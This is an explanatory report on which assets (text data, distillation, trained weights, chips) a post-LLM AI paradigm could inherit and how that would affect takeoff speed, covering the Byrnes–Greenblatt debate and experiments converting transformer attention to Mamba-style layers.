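# What a new AI paradigm could inherit from large language models, and whether that would make the shift smoother or more sudden

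## What could be inherited, and what "smooth" and "sudden" mean

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Developers build almost all LLMs with the same network design, the transformer, and train them in roughly the same way on roughly the same chips. A different kind of AI may one day overtake them. In this report, LLMs are the incumbent and that new kind of AI is the successor. The successor's builders could inherit text that others have collected and cleaned, trained networks that they can query or take apart, and datacenters full of chips. How much of this they could use depends mostly on how different the successor is from an LLM. People disagree about whether this inheritance would make the change smoother or more sudden, and they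 do not all mean the same thing by "sudden".

### How developers make an LLM

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of them. The weights start out random. Training repeatedly feeds the network an example, measures the error in its output, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Whatever an LLM has learned is stored in its weights.

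Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the transformer architecture, a mechanism called attention lets each token draw on the other tokens in view, and a separate set of weights then processes each token on its own. The training objective, which is distinct from the architecture, is the rule for scoring errors. Most LLMs are trained to predict the next token. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the one that came next in the text.

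Leading developers publish little about their training runs, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, documents the whole process for its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 32 billion weights. The team cleaned about 9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and similar sources, then selected a mix of 5.9 trillion. Pretraining, the long first stage, used 5.5 trillion of these. Two short stages followed, one with more mathematics, code and worked answers, the other with more long documents. In post-training, the model imitated worked examples, including long passages of machine-written reasoning, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally received rewards for good answers, many of which a program could check. The whole run took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which at $2 per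 chip-hour comes to $2.75 million, excluding the research needed to design the training process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in the middle stages and 45 billion, less than 1% of the total, in post-training. A successor that could start from a pretrained network would therefore skip most of the training. Token counts exaggerate pretraining's importance, though. Post-training took about 9 of the larger model's 56 days of training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

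### The assets, and the condition on each

Human-made data is the easiest asset to carry over. Any successor that learns from text, images or recordings can use it, whatever its internal design. The successor would also benefit from the cleaning already done, which is much of the work of preparing the data. A system that learned only by acting in a simulated world would get less from this data.

Synthetic data is training material that a model has written or rewritten, such as the reasoning passages in Olmo 3's post-training. Its quality depends on the model that produced it. Once written, it can be reused like any other file, under the same condition as human text.

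A successor's builders could also ask an existing LLM (the teacher) questions and train the new model (the student) on the answers. The student has to be able to learn from examples of good output, but its internal design can be quite different from the teacher's.

Trained weights are much harder to reuse. Each weight is the strength of one connection in a particular network, and in a network with different connections it would be no more useful than a random number. A successor can therefore reuse the weights only if its network largely matches the old one.

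Design components are the parts and tools that are not learned from the training text the way weights are. They include the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces, as well as layer types, training code and test suites. A new system can reuse any that fit its design. Such reuse is already routine. For example, Olmo 3's tokenizer derives from one of OpenAI's, and its architecture derives from the original transformer of 2017.

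Today's chips would be useful to a successor whose algorithm can do many calculations at once, because that is how the graphics processing units (GPUs) that train LLMs get their speed. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that the calculations within a training step run in parallel, but the steps run one after another, and every chip must share its results before the next step can begin. An algorithm made of one long chain of small calculations, each depending on the one before, would leave most of a GPU idle. The rest of a datacenter (power supply, cooling, the building) probably depends less on the algorithm, since other chips could be installed there.

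The condition on chips also affects which successors are likely to appear. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that research ideas often win because they suit the hardware and software of the day, and that specialised chips make it increasingly costly to try anything else. If so, an idea that runs badly on GPUs may never get a large-scale test, and the successors that do emerge would tend to fit the existing chips, whether or not they are the best ideas.

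### From close to distant successors

A successor to large language models is close if it keeps most of their network or training method, and distant if it learns by a different algorithm. Most proposals fall between the two, and three cases illustrate the range.

Near the close end, builders put a new layer into the same network. In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced the attention in a trained transformer of about a billion weights with a layer based on Mamba, and kept the rest of each layer. Mamba's computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while attention's grows with the square of the length. The new model predicted text almost as well as the original, with a perplexity of 14.01 against 13.86 (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). Earlier attempts at direct transfer had lost much of the original's performance, so even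 this small change needed care.

A further step is to keep the network but change the training objective. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned ordinary LLMs of up to 100 billion weights into diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens and can produce several at once instead of writing strictly from left to right. They report that switching objectives abruptly often makes training unstable and badly damages what the model already knew. They therefore started by treating the LLM as a diffusion model that fills in blocks of one token, then widened the blocks in steps to 4,096 tokens.

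The paradigm furthest from LLMs would be a new learning algorithm. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes an AI that learns the way the human brain does, built by a small team with very little computing power. Such a system could not use LLM weights, and whether it could benefit from a teacher is disputed. In the exchange below the post, Byrnes grants that learning to predict what people do would help a brain-like AI, but expects that building in a reflex to copy them would hinder it. Greenblatt replies that nearly every paradigm leaves room for some imitation, and that developers would add it to get results earlier.

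| Asset | New layer, same network | New objective, same network | New learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made and synthetic data | Usable | Usable | Usable if it learns from such material |
| Teacher's outputs | Usable | Usable | Disputed |
| Trained weights | Most | Nearly all, as a starting point | None directly |
| Design components | Most | Most | Few |
| Chips | Usable | Usable | Usable if it runs in parallel |

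Hybrid models, which combine components of the incumbent and the successor, make the distinctions in the last column less clear. For example, a brain-like learner that included an LLM would still use LLM weights, even though its algorithm would be distant from an LLM's.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs or internal states. Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed large collections of models into single small models that behaved nearly the same. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) generalised the method and named it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*.

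The gain comes from the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers. Suppose a network has to sort a photograph of a dog into one of four classes. The ordinary training target puts all the probability on the correct class. The teacher's figures below come from *Dark knowledge*, the slides of a talk by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean.

| | Cow | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single correct answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
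| Teacher's probabilities | 0.000001 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.000000001 |
| The same, softened (T = 5) | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

From the top row a student can learn only that this is a dog. The teacher's row adds that the animal looks somewhat like a cat, and that cow would be a thousand times likelier a mistake than car. But probabilities of a millionth have almost no effect on training, so the method first softens them. If $z_i$ is the teacher's raw score for class $i$, its softened probability is

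$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising it to 5 gives the bottom row. The order of the classes survives, and the small values are now large enough to learn from. For an LLM the classes are the tokens of its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, and there is one such row for every position in the text. A student that sees only the teacher's written answers gets the top row again, with the teacher's choice of token in place of the human author's.

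Soft targets can greatly reduce the data a new model needs. In a speech-recognition test by Hinton and colleagues, a model trained on the full data classified 58.9% of short sound segments correctly. A new model trained on only 3% of the data peaked at 44.5% without the first model's soft targets and reached 57.0% with them.

These early experiments passed knowledge between fairly conventional neural networks, so they provide little evidence about a really different kind of student. There is a conceptual reason to think distillation could also work for such a student. Hinton and colleagues treat a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of the weights that implement it, so any system able to learn that mapping could in principle acquire the knowledge. But distillation needs an existing teacher, so, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, it cannot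 directly advance the state of the art. It can bring a successor up towards the incumbent's level, but the successor would need strengths of its own to go well beyond it.

### Compute overhang

Chips raise a timing problem that most other assets do not. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. Many such systems could then be running soon after the first. In the opposite case, the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, and powerful AI stays rare for a while. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) offers a parallel to the overhang case in the World Wide Web, which became widely known so quickly because people already had computers and modems.

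*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, by the pseudonymous writer devrandom (2024), estimates how many copies of an LLM could run on the cluster that trained it. Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on roughly 24,000 GPUs, each of which could generate about 2,000 tokens a second. If one running copy needs 40 tokens a second, the cluster could run 24,000 × 2,000 ÷ 40 = 1.2 million copies. As devrandom concedes, a new paradigm might need smaller training clusters, which would reduce this number. But if the new algorithm suited the chips that now serve LLMs, its builders might be able to run copies on those too.

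*Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that researchers define the term in several incompatible ways, one being that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up. A commenter there proposes another definition, that AI developers are a few insights away from needing much less computing power. Here, a compute overhang is hardware that already exists in quantity when someone finds software that can exploit it. The hardware need not be idle. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, found leading laboratories worried that they had bought too little. Most of the chips a successor could use are already in commercial use, and somebody would have to decide to divert them.

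### Three meanings of "sudden"

Takeoff is the usual word for the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and writers call it fast or slow. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects about a dozen ways to distinguish the two. A paradigm change is a narrower event that could come before or during takeoff, but calling it "sudden" is ambiguous in much the same way.

"Sudden" can refer to the size of the step in the best available capability. Katja Grace of AI Impacts measures such steps in years of earlier progress. If the best LLMs gain 10 points a year on some test and the successor scores 30 points above that trend, the step equals three years of progress. The result depends on how one extrapolates the trend, and the faster LLMs were already improving, the fewer years a given gain equals.

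Suddenness can also be measured in calendar time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an AI takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. (Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses economic growth instead, and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.) For a change of paradigm, the relevant period runs from the successor's first notable result until it overtakes the incumbent. The length of this period can vary independently of the size of the step. For example, a method might remain a curiosity for fifteen years and then far outperform the incumbent, while a converted LLM might match the original model within weeks of the first paper but never rise above the old trend.

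Finally, a change can seem sudden because very few actors hold the new system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson argued over this for years. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to outgrow everyone else's ability to control it. Hanson expected progress to be spread over many projects, but also thought machine intelligence could have the world economy doubling within months, so concentration and speed are separate questions. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, also treats them separately, as "polarity" and "speed". The assets a successor needs affect how many actors could hold it. A system that runs on public data and rented chips could be in dozens of laboratories soon after publication, whereas one that has to start from the weights of an unreleased model would at first belong to the company that has them.

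## Arguments that inheritance smooths the shift, and arguments that it sharpens it

AI safety researchers Steven Byrnes and Ryan Greenblatt disagree about most steps of a paradigm change, which they debated in the comments on Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 1*. Byrnes expects a distant successor that takes almost nothing from LLMs and goes from obscurity to superintelligence in two years or less, where superintelligence means AI that reasons much better and faster than people in nearly every field. Greenblatt expects the early, weak versions of any successor to draw on LLMs and their data, which would make the change slower and easier to see coming. His view builds on an older argument that technology usually improves in small steps.

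### The general case for small steps

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will usually build it first. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still change the world, so the upheaval would begin before the full version arrived. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate by the blogger Scott Alexander, adds that British output followed a smooth exponential curve through the Industrial Revolution. World output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano defines takeoff speed in terms of economic growth, and by that definition he expects a slow takeoff.

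A new paradigm starts out less capable than LLMs and improves. If it looks promising, investors and rival laboratories fund it before it catches up, so many people have been following it for a while by the time it overtakes them. The shift would be sudden only if hardly anyone took the new method seriously until it was already far ahead.

Byrnes concedes in *Foom & Doom 1* that such cases are rare where large profits are at stake. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Whether a field is crowded also depends on how broadly one defines it. AI as a whole is crowded, but an unfashionable learning algorithm may have a dozen people working on it, and progress in a field that small can come in jumps. Christiano's argument therefore makes a sudden change less likely but doesn't rule it out, and how much less likely depends on what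 kind of successor arrives.

### What Byrnes expects, and why

Byrnes argues from the human brain. He regards the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, and he points out that the whole design has to fit in a fairly small genome. With that design almost unchanged, humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets. He infers that a fairly simple and much more powerful learning algorithm exists, that LLMs do not have it, and that somebody will eventually find it.

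One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* doubts that much better algorithms remain to be found. Several rival designs, including Mamba, match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that performance depends mostly on scale, whatever the algorithm. Another commenter replies that the rivals may all share a limit of the overall approach. The evidence fits both views, since all these designs are similar to the transformer and nobody has yet tried anything like Byrnes's algorithm at scale.

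Byrnes estimates from what the brain does that one gaming GPU would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch, with less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the LLMs of 2022. GPT-4, trained at about that time, took some 2×10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP), so a thousandth is 2×10²². In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten H100 chips for a couple of weeks, or 140 chip-days. The Olmo 3 run, modest by industry standards, took about 57,000 chip-days. At the same $2 per chip-hour, Byrnes's training run would cost less than $7,000.

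That figure is a guess, and Byrnes leaves its defence to other writings. The conclusion that many people could afford the training is more secure than the figure. A commenter puts the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3×10²³ FLOP, 15 times Byrnes's number, and its price in 2025 at about $200,000. Even at that price, thousands of organisations could afford the training.

Byrnes's second estimate is that superintelligence will take another 0 to 30 person-years of research once the new paradigm does anything impressive. He compares this with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid LLM progress in which the same gap takes millions of person-years. In calendar time, he estimates zero to two years, and he does not rule out a single training run that reaches both impressive results and superintelligence in the same week. In a 2026 interview on the podcast *Doom Debates*, he again forecast a short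 gap, of one or two years or less, and added that the forecast does not depend on AI improving itself.

*Foom & Doom 1* attributes the short gap to how the two kinds of system learn. It says LLMs get almost all their power from imitating human text, which quickly gives them a great deal of ability but limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like learner would have to start from nothing, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Byrnes argues that anything capable of stopping it short of superintelligence would also have stopped it earlier, before it could use language or do useful intellectual work. On this account, most of the difficulty comes before anyone outside the project has a reason to pay attention.

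LLMs make that obscure stage longer. They can already do a lot, and a new paradigm will struggle to attract money or attention until it does something they cannot. Its unfinished parts would not be of much use in the meantime either. In the *Doom Debates* interview, Byrnes compares LLMs to airplanes and the successor to a rocket. Inventing a heat-resistant tile for rockets does nothing to improve airplanes. He worries that researchers dismiss work on new paradigms because it does not improve LLMs.

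This is a good argument that people would notice the new paradigm late, but it doesn't show that little work would remain by then. One commenter asked Byrnes why he expects a lot of work to be followed by very little, when it could be followed by a lot more. His answer has to rely on his claim that the brain's abilities come from a simple algorithm. If they come from many separate tricks instead, researchers could build an impressive system with some of them and still need years to find the rest.

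### Could the successor learn by imitation?

Greenblatt's main reply, in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, is that nearly every paradigm lets developers mix imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Although human brains do not imitate on the scale that LLMs do, developers could modify a brain-like algorithm and train it to imitate the best data using, say, 10²⁶ FLOP. That is five times the training compute of GPT-4, and 5,000 times what Byrnes thinks the whole job requires. People would then see a weak version of the successor first, while the new algorithm was still immature.

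Byrnes answers with an example that contrasts an LLM with a person, Alice. An LLM that keeps seeing a phrase in a certain context during training will start producing the phrase in that context. When Alice hears Bob say something she does not understand, she asks him what he means. Byrnes expects that a module in Alice's brain that made her repeat Bob's words by reflex would interfere with her learning. Knowing what Bob would say in a given situation does help her, but Byrnes calls this prediction and does not object to it.

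Greenblatt replies that he had in mind a largely unconscious kind of learning from examples, not a reflex. LLMs that train on miscellaneous code get better at all kinds of other tasks, and he thinks people learn in a similar way, but with far less data and worse memory. He does not mind whether this is called imitation or prediction, so long as data from humans makes the passage through the human range more gradual. He also thinks Byrnes has tested the wrong thing, because developers only need some way to get value out of imitation data, whether or not the brain's own algorithm can absorb it directly.

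Greenblatt has the stronger argument. The Alice case shows that one crude way of adding imitation could do harm, but it doesn't rule out the many other ways. And if prediction helps, as Byrnes accepts, then a new paradigm can draw on the largest asset there is, the text that people and LLMs have written. A system that can predict what an expert would do next can use that prediction when it is stuck, even if it never copies the expert automatically.

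But Byrnes also expects any hybrid that includes imitation to be no better than an LLM, and his forecast covers only the period between AI first doing impressive things that LLMs cannot do and AI reaching superintelligence. A hybrid that merely matches LLMs is therefore no evidence against him. Evidence against him would be a hybrid that clearly beats LLMs at something important and then stays well short of superintelligence for years. Nobody in the exchange shows that such a hybrid is possible, but Byrnes's argument against it ultimately rests on his intuition that imitation would be a hindrance.

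### Would weak versions come first?

Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that early versions could be useful even without imitation, because evolution improves designs through small changes that each have to help. If it built the brain's algorithm out of, say, 20 innovations, each of them must have been useful on its own. Researchers who had found a few of them might have a system that was very expensive to run, or about as capable as an unskilled person, and would still have to discover the others.

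A reply in the same thread points out that researchers may not follow evolution's route. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone copying a modern engine piece by piece might see no movement until the last piece was in place. The right comparison depends on how people find the successor. A team that reverse-engineers the brain may likewise see nothing work until it has every piece. A team that has to show better test results every few months will mostly find ideas that each help on their own.

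The commenters also disagree about whether parts of a successor could improve LLMs. Byrnes thinks not, because the essential part is the cortex's learning algorithm, and LLM developers already know about the brain's other tricks, such as learning from rewards. A commenter who has modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, suspects instead that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, so future AI would look like "some extra stuff stapled to an LLM". If so, the successor would inherit the LLM's trained weights, and the change would be much smoother. Neuroscientists can't yet settle the question. Byrnes himself says there are dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do.

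Byrnes challenges anyone who expects a gradual change to name an obstacle that would let the new paradigm produce impressive results but block superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He cannot think of one. Greenblatt suggests inefficiency. The first version that matches top human experts might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime, and reducing that would take a long series of algorithmic improvements. He therefore expects someone with a very large cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

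The cost of training also affects how much warning there is. Byrnes expects the cheap successor he describes to stay in the laboratory, since a team that needs very few chips doesn't need to impress investors and would rather improve its model than sell it. Greenblatt's expensive early version would need a large company behind it, and large companies have budgets, customers and competitors who watch them. But inheritance would ease the shortage of chips that holds this version back. Greenblatt notes that scaling up would be fast if the big LLM datacenters were still there. Without those datacenters, an inefficient successor would have to wait for chip factories, but if they were available and their chips suited the new algorithm, it could go from a small demonstration to a very large training run as soon as somebody gave it the machines.

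### What the history of LLMs suggests

Both sides appeal to how quickly LLMs became more efficient. If a new method needs a long tail of improvements, as Greenblatt believes, the change will take years. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that the tail was short for LLMs. He estimates that, apart from the transformer, better core algorithms have cut the compute needed for training by less than a factor of 10 since 2018.

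Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests the saving might break down as follows.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Could a successor inherit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | Yes, if it runs on similar chips |
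| Better training data | 8 | Yes, if it learns from text |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | Mostly not |
| Tuning to a particular setup | 2.5 | Mostly not |

The last column is an inference from the conditions on each asset. A successor that trained on text and ran on similar chips would have the first two factors, together a 48-fold saving, from its first day. Its developers would have to achieve only the remaining 12.5-fold saving. A brain-like learner would get less from the data, but Byrnes also expects it to need less, because its abilities would not come from training data. He adds that a system that needs little compute would allow much faster experiments, and he takes both points as further reasons to expect a sudden change.

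Byrnes admits that the breakdown is rough, and he has never trained an LLM. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4x a year, which would compound to about 16,000x over seven years. Byrnes suspects that this counts some gains twice, once as better software and again as more chips. He grants that Amodei knows far more about the subject, so Byrnes's reading of the history deserves only moderate weight.

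The record of past progress doesn't fully support either side. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested key innovations from 2012 to 2023 in small models and found that they explained less than a 10-fold gain in efficiency, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain over the period. Byrnes, drawing on their work, attributes much of the difference to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. These were the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that the benefit of many past improvements also grew with scale, and treats this as weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to future progress.

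If successors follow this pattern, the first striking results will come from someone with a large cluster, as Greenblatt expects, and a basement project is unlikely to produce them. But a method whose advantage grows with scale looks ordinary in small tests, so outsiders, and perhaps its developers, would see how good it was only when someone ran it at full size. Large clusters did not exist yet when researchers adopted the transformer, so its advantage emerged over years as companies built them. Those clusters now exist, so a successor's advantage could show up in one run.

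### Alexander's argument: starting where LLMs stop

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander addresses people who think that AI is a distant worry because LLMs will need replacing. He first estimates how soon the replacement could come, using Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will last about as long again. In its usual form, if $t$ years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than another $s$ years is

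$$P(\text{wait} > s) = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

The transformer came out nine years ago, so the rule gives a 50% chance of waiting more than nine more years for a comparable breakthrough. The chance of an arrival reaches 25% when $t/(t+s)$ equals three quarters, which gives $s = t/3$, or three years. For a breakthrough as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the same calculation gives about five years. The rule uses no information about AI, so these figures mainly show that a new paradigm need not be far off.

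He also argues that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, which they have now done. A leading laboratory that believed in a new paradigm could therefore quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. He thinks laboratories will not risk much on alternatives while LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stall, he predicts a few months of confusion while the laboratories try out proposals they already have, after which progress would resume from where it left off, at the same rate.

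These claims are in tension. Let $L(C)$ be what an LLM can do after training with compute $C$, let $S(C)$ be the same for the successor, and let $C^*$ be the most compute anyone has. The change in capability at the switch is $S(C^*) - L(C^*)$. If labs test the successor at every scale and switch as soon as it matches LLMs, the change is close to zero, which is the smooth continuation Alexander describes. But he also expects labs to neglect alternatives until LLMs stall. In that case, nobody will have measured $S(C^*)$ before the switch, and the first full-sized run could perform worse than the best LLMs, as well as them or far better.

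Alexander's argument also doesn't show that progress would continue at the same rate. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes points to a 2020 study in which LSTMs and transformers followed different curves as researchers increased their compute. A new paradigm might roughly keep to the old trend if hardware growth sets the pace, but if it turns extra compute into ability at a different rate, the trend will change slope at the switch even without a jump. Alexander's argument is a good reason to doubt that a change of paradigm would bring a long pause, but it is much less useful for judging whether the change would be smooth.

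### Knowledge below the frontier, compute above it

The two kinds of inheritance have most of their effect at different levels of capability. While the successor is below the LLM frontier (the best that LLMs can do when the successor appears), human text and LLM outputs can fill in what it has not learned for itself. A weak version is then useful sooner, and developers can add it to an existing product as one component of a hybrid. This makes the step in capability smaller and lets outsiders see early versions. The change could still be fast, because a successor that learns from these sources can also catch up faster than one that has to discover everything.

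Once the successor surpasses the best LLMs, it has no stronger LLM to learn from. It has to find things out for itself, and how fast it does so depends partly on how many experiments it can run, how large its developers can make it and how many copies can work at once. Existing datacenters increase all three. If the chips suit the new algorithm, its developers could begin this stage immediately, using hardware that took the LLM industry years to build.

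LLMs can also contribute research labour, which could smooth the shift or sharpen it. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects them to help find the new paradigm only in the way that search engines and programming tools help. That now looks like an underestimate, because in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 claim about distances between points in a plane. AI systems doing research might find a successor early, while it is still weak, which would give more warning. But once it was working, they would also shorten the remaining development. Thirty person-years of work would take 1,000 agents 11 days at human speed if the work divided perfectly, which research rarely does. A long tail of improvements might need thousands of person-years, which would still take the same agents years.

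Better LLMs also raise the frontier that a successor has to pass. In the *Doom Debates* interview, Byrnes withdrew his earlier description of the future of LLMs as a "plateau" and said that their present abilities would have surprised him if he had been forced to guess. A higher frontier makes the shift smoother in capability, because a successor of a given strength takes a smaller step when it passes LLMs. But the shift comes with less warning, because the successor has to be stronger before anyone notices it, so less time may remain between the first public sign and superintelligence.

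Even Byrnes's successor, which would take little from LLMs in training, would inherit their chips afterwards. If one gaming GPU can run a human-level mind at human speed, the hardware that serves LLMs could run many copies, and *Foom & Doom 1* puts the number at hundreds of millions by the time such a system exists. Low training compute thus makes the overhang larger, because existing chips can run more copies when each copy needs fewer of them.

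## Experiments that replace attention in a trained transformer

Unlike Byrnes's brain-like learner, a close successor to LLMs can start from an LLM's weights. Replacing a trained transformer's attention with layers that need less compute often takes well under 1% as much training as the original model did, and the new model scores close to the old one on most short tests. It is mainly worse at recall, the ability to look up a particular detail in a long text.

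### Why attention is costly, and what the alternatives do

For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query with the key of every token so far and adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. If queries and keys have $d$ numbers each, the output for token $t$ is

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}\, v_i$$

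This weighting is called softmax. Its exponentials exaggerate differences, so one very good match can dominate the sum. Token $t$ requires $t$ comparisons, so a text of $n$ tokens requires $n(n+1)/2$. That is about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 tokens and 50 million for 10,000. The model must also keep every past key and value in memory while it generates text.

Linear attention replaces the exponential with a simple product, $\phi(q_t) \cdot \phi(k_i)$, where the feature map $\phi$ turns one list of numbers into another. The layer can then add up keys and values as they arrive and apply the query at the end. Leaving out the denominator,

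$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)\,v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = \phi(q_t)^\top S_t$$

The memory $S_t$ is a grid of numbers whose size never changes. Each new token therefore costs the same however long the text is.

Mamba belongs to a family called state-space models, which also update a fixed-size memory one token at a time:

$$h_t = \Lambda_t \odot h_{t-1} + B_t\,x_t^\top, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input, $h_t$ is the memory, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The network computes new $B_t$, $C_t$ and $\Lambda_t$ for each token. The entries of $\Lambda_t$ determine how much of the old memory is kept. If they all equal 1, all of it is kept, and the equations are those of linear attention written with different symbols.

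| Mamba | Linear attention | Role |
|---|---|---|
| $B_t$ | $\phi(k_t)$ | Where in memory to store the token |
| $x_t$ | $v_t$ | What to store |
| $C_t$ | $\phi(q_t)$ | What to look up |
| $\Lambda_t$ | 1 | How much old memory to keep |

### Apple's conversion, step by step

Moudgil and colleagues at Apple used this correspondence to turn Pythia-1B, an openly available transformer, into a Mamba-like model. Converting it directly failed, with perplexity staying above 100, so they converted it to linear attention first.

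They began with the feature map. A map that reproduced the exponential exactly would need infinitely long lists, and the usual short approximations lose softmax's ability to concentrate on a few tokens. The team therefore used an earlier method, Hedgehog, which learns the map with a small one-layer network, $\phi(x) = \sigma(Wx + b)$, where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. They copied everything else from the teacher, froze it, and trained only $W$ and $b$ over 1 billion tokens, until each layer's output resembled that of the teacher's layer.

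Next they built the Mamba layer. They set $B_t$, $C_t$ and $x_t$ to their counterparts in the table and $\Lambda_t$ to 1. Standard Mamba does not transform its input into a value, so they added that step. They also restored the missing denominator by attaching an extra 1 to every value, which makes the memory keep a running total of the weights to divide by. Mamba also has a short convolution that blends neighbouring tokens and a gate that scales the output, and they initialized both to leave the signal unchanged. The new layer therefore initially computed the same output as the linear attention layer.

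Finally, the team trained the whole network except the embeddings (which turn tokens into numbers and back) to predict the next token in another 9 billion tokens of web text. Mamba's extra parts could now be trained to do something useful.

The student reached a perplexity of 14.01, against the teacher's 13.86, after training on 10 billion tokens, about 3% of the 300 billion in Pythia's original run. The two stages took about 33 hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips, or roughly 260 chip-hours. Perplexity was worse when the whole training budget went to one stage, at 25.71 for the feature map alone and 15.74 for the final training alone. The best split gave 10% of the budget to the feature map.

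These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. In the first version, a programming error kept Mamba's decay settings, the $\Lambda_t$ above, from training properly. The team fixed the error, moved to the newer Mamba-2 and reran every experiment.

Average prediction error doesn't show that the student fell further behind the teacher on some tasks than on others. On Lambada, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the student scored 32.7% and the teacher 42.1%. The missing word appears earlier in about 80% of the passages, so looking back helps. The two models scored nearly the same on several other tests, but Pythia-1B does little better than guessing on some of them, so those results are not very informative.

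The student is faster than the teacher on long texts. With 16,000 tokens of context, it could generate 8.5 times as many tokens per second as the teacher on the same chip, but with 1,000 tokens it generated 0.66 times as many.

### What other conversions cost and lost

Many newer conversions follow a recipe from Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*. It copies the old attention weights into the new layers wherever the two designs have matching parts, then trains each new layer to reproduce the output of the one it replaces. After that comes ordinary distillation of the whole network, which usually measures the mismatch between teacher and student by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

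$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_y p_T(y)\,\log\frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}$$

where $p_T(y)$ and $p_S(y)$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token $y$. It is zero only when the two agree completely. A last stage trains the student on longer texts.

With this recipe, Goldstein and colleagues converted models of up to 72 billion weights, the largest for under $2,000. Their 32-billion-weight conversion took about 260 chip-hours. Training Olmo 3, a model of the same size, from scratch took nearly 1.4 million chip-hours, about 5,000 times as many, though on a different make of chip.

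Two methods from 2024 are now out of date. *Transformers to SSMs* (2024) introduced MOHAWK, which converted Microsoft's small Phi-1.5 model into a Mamba model. *LoLCATs* (2024) used only 40 million training tokens. The models it produced did well on simple tests, but the version with no softmax attention scored below chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Goldstein and colleagues suspect this was because LoLCATs trained too few weights and used too simple a form of linear attention.

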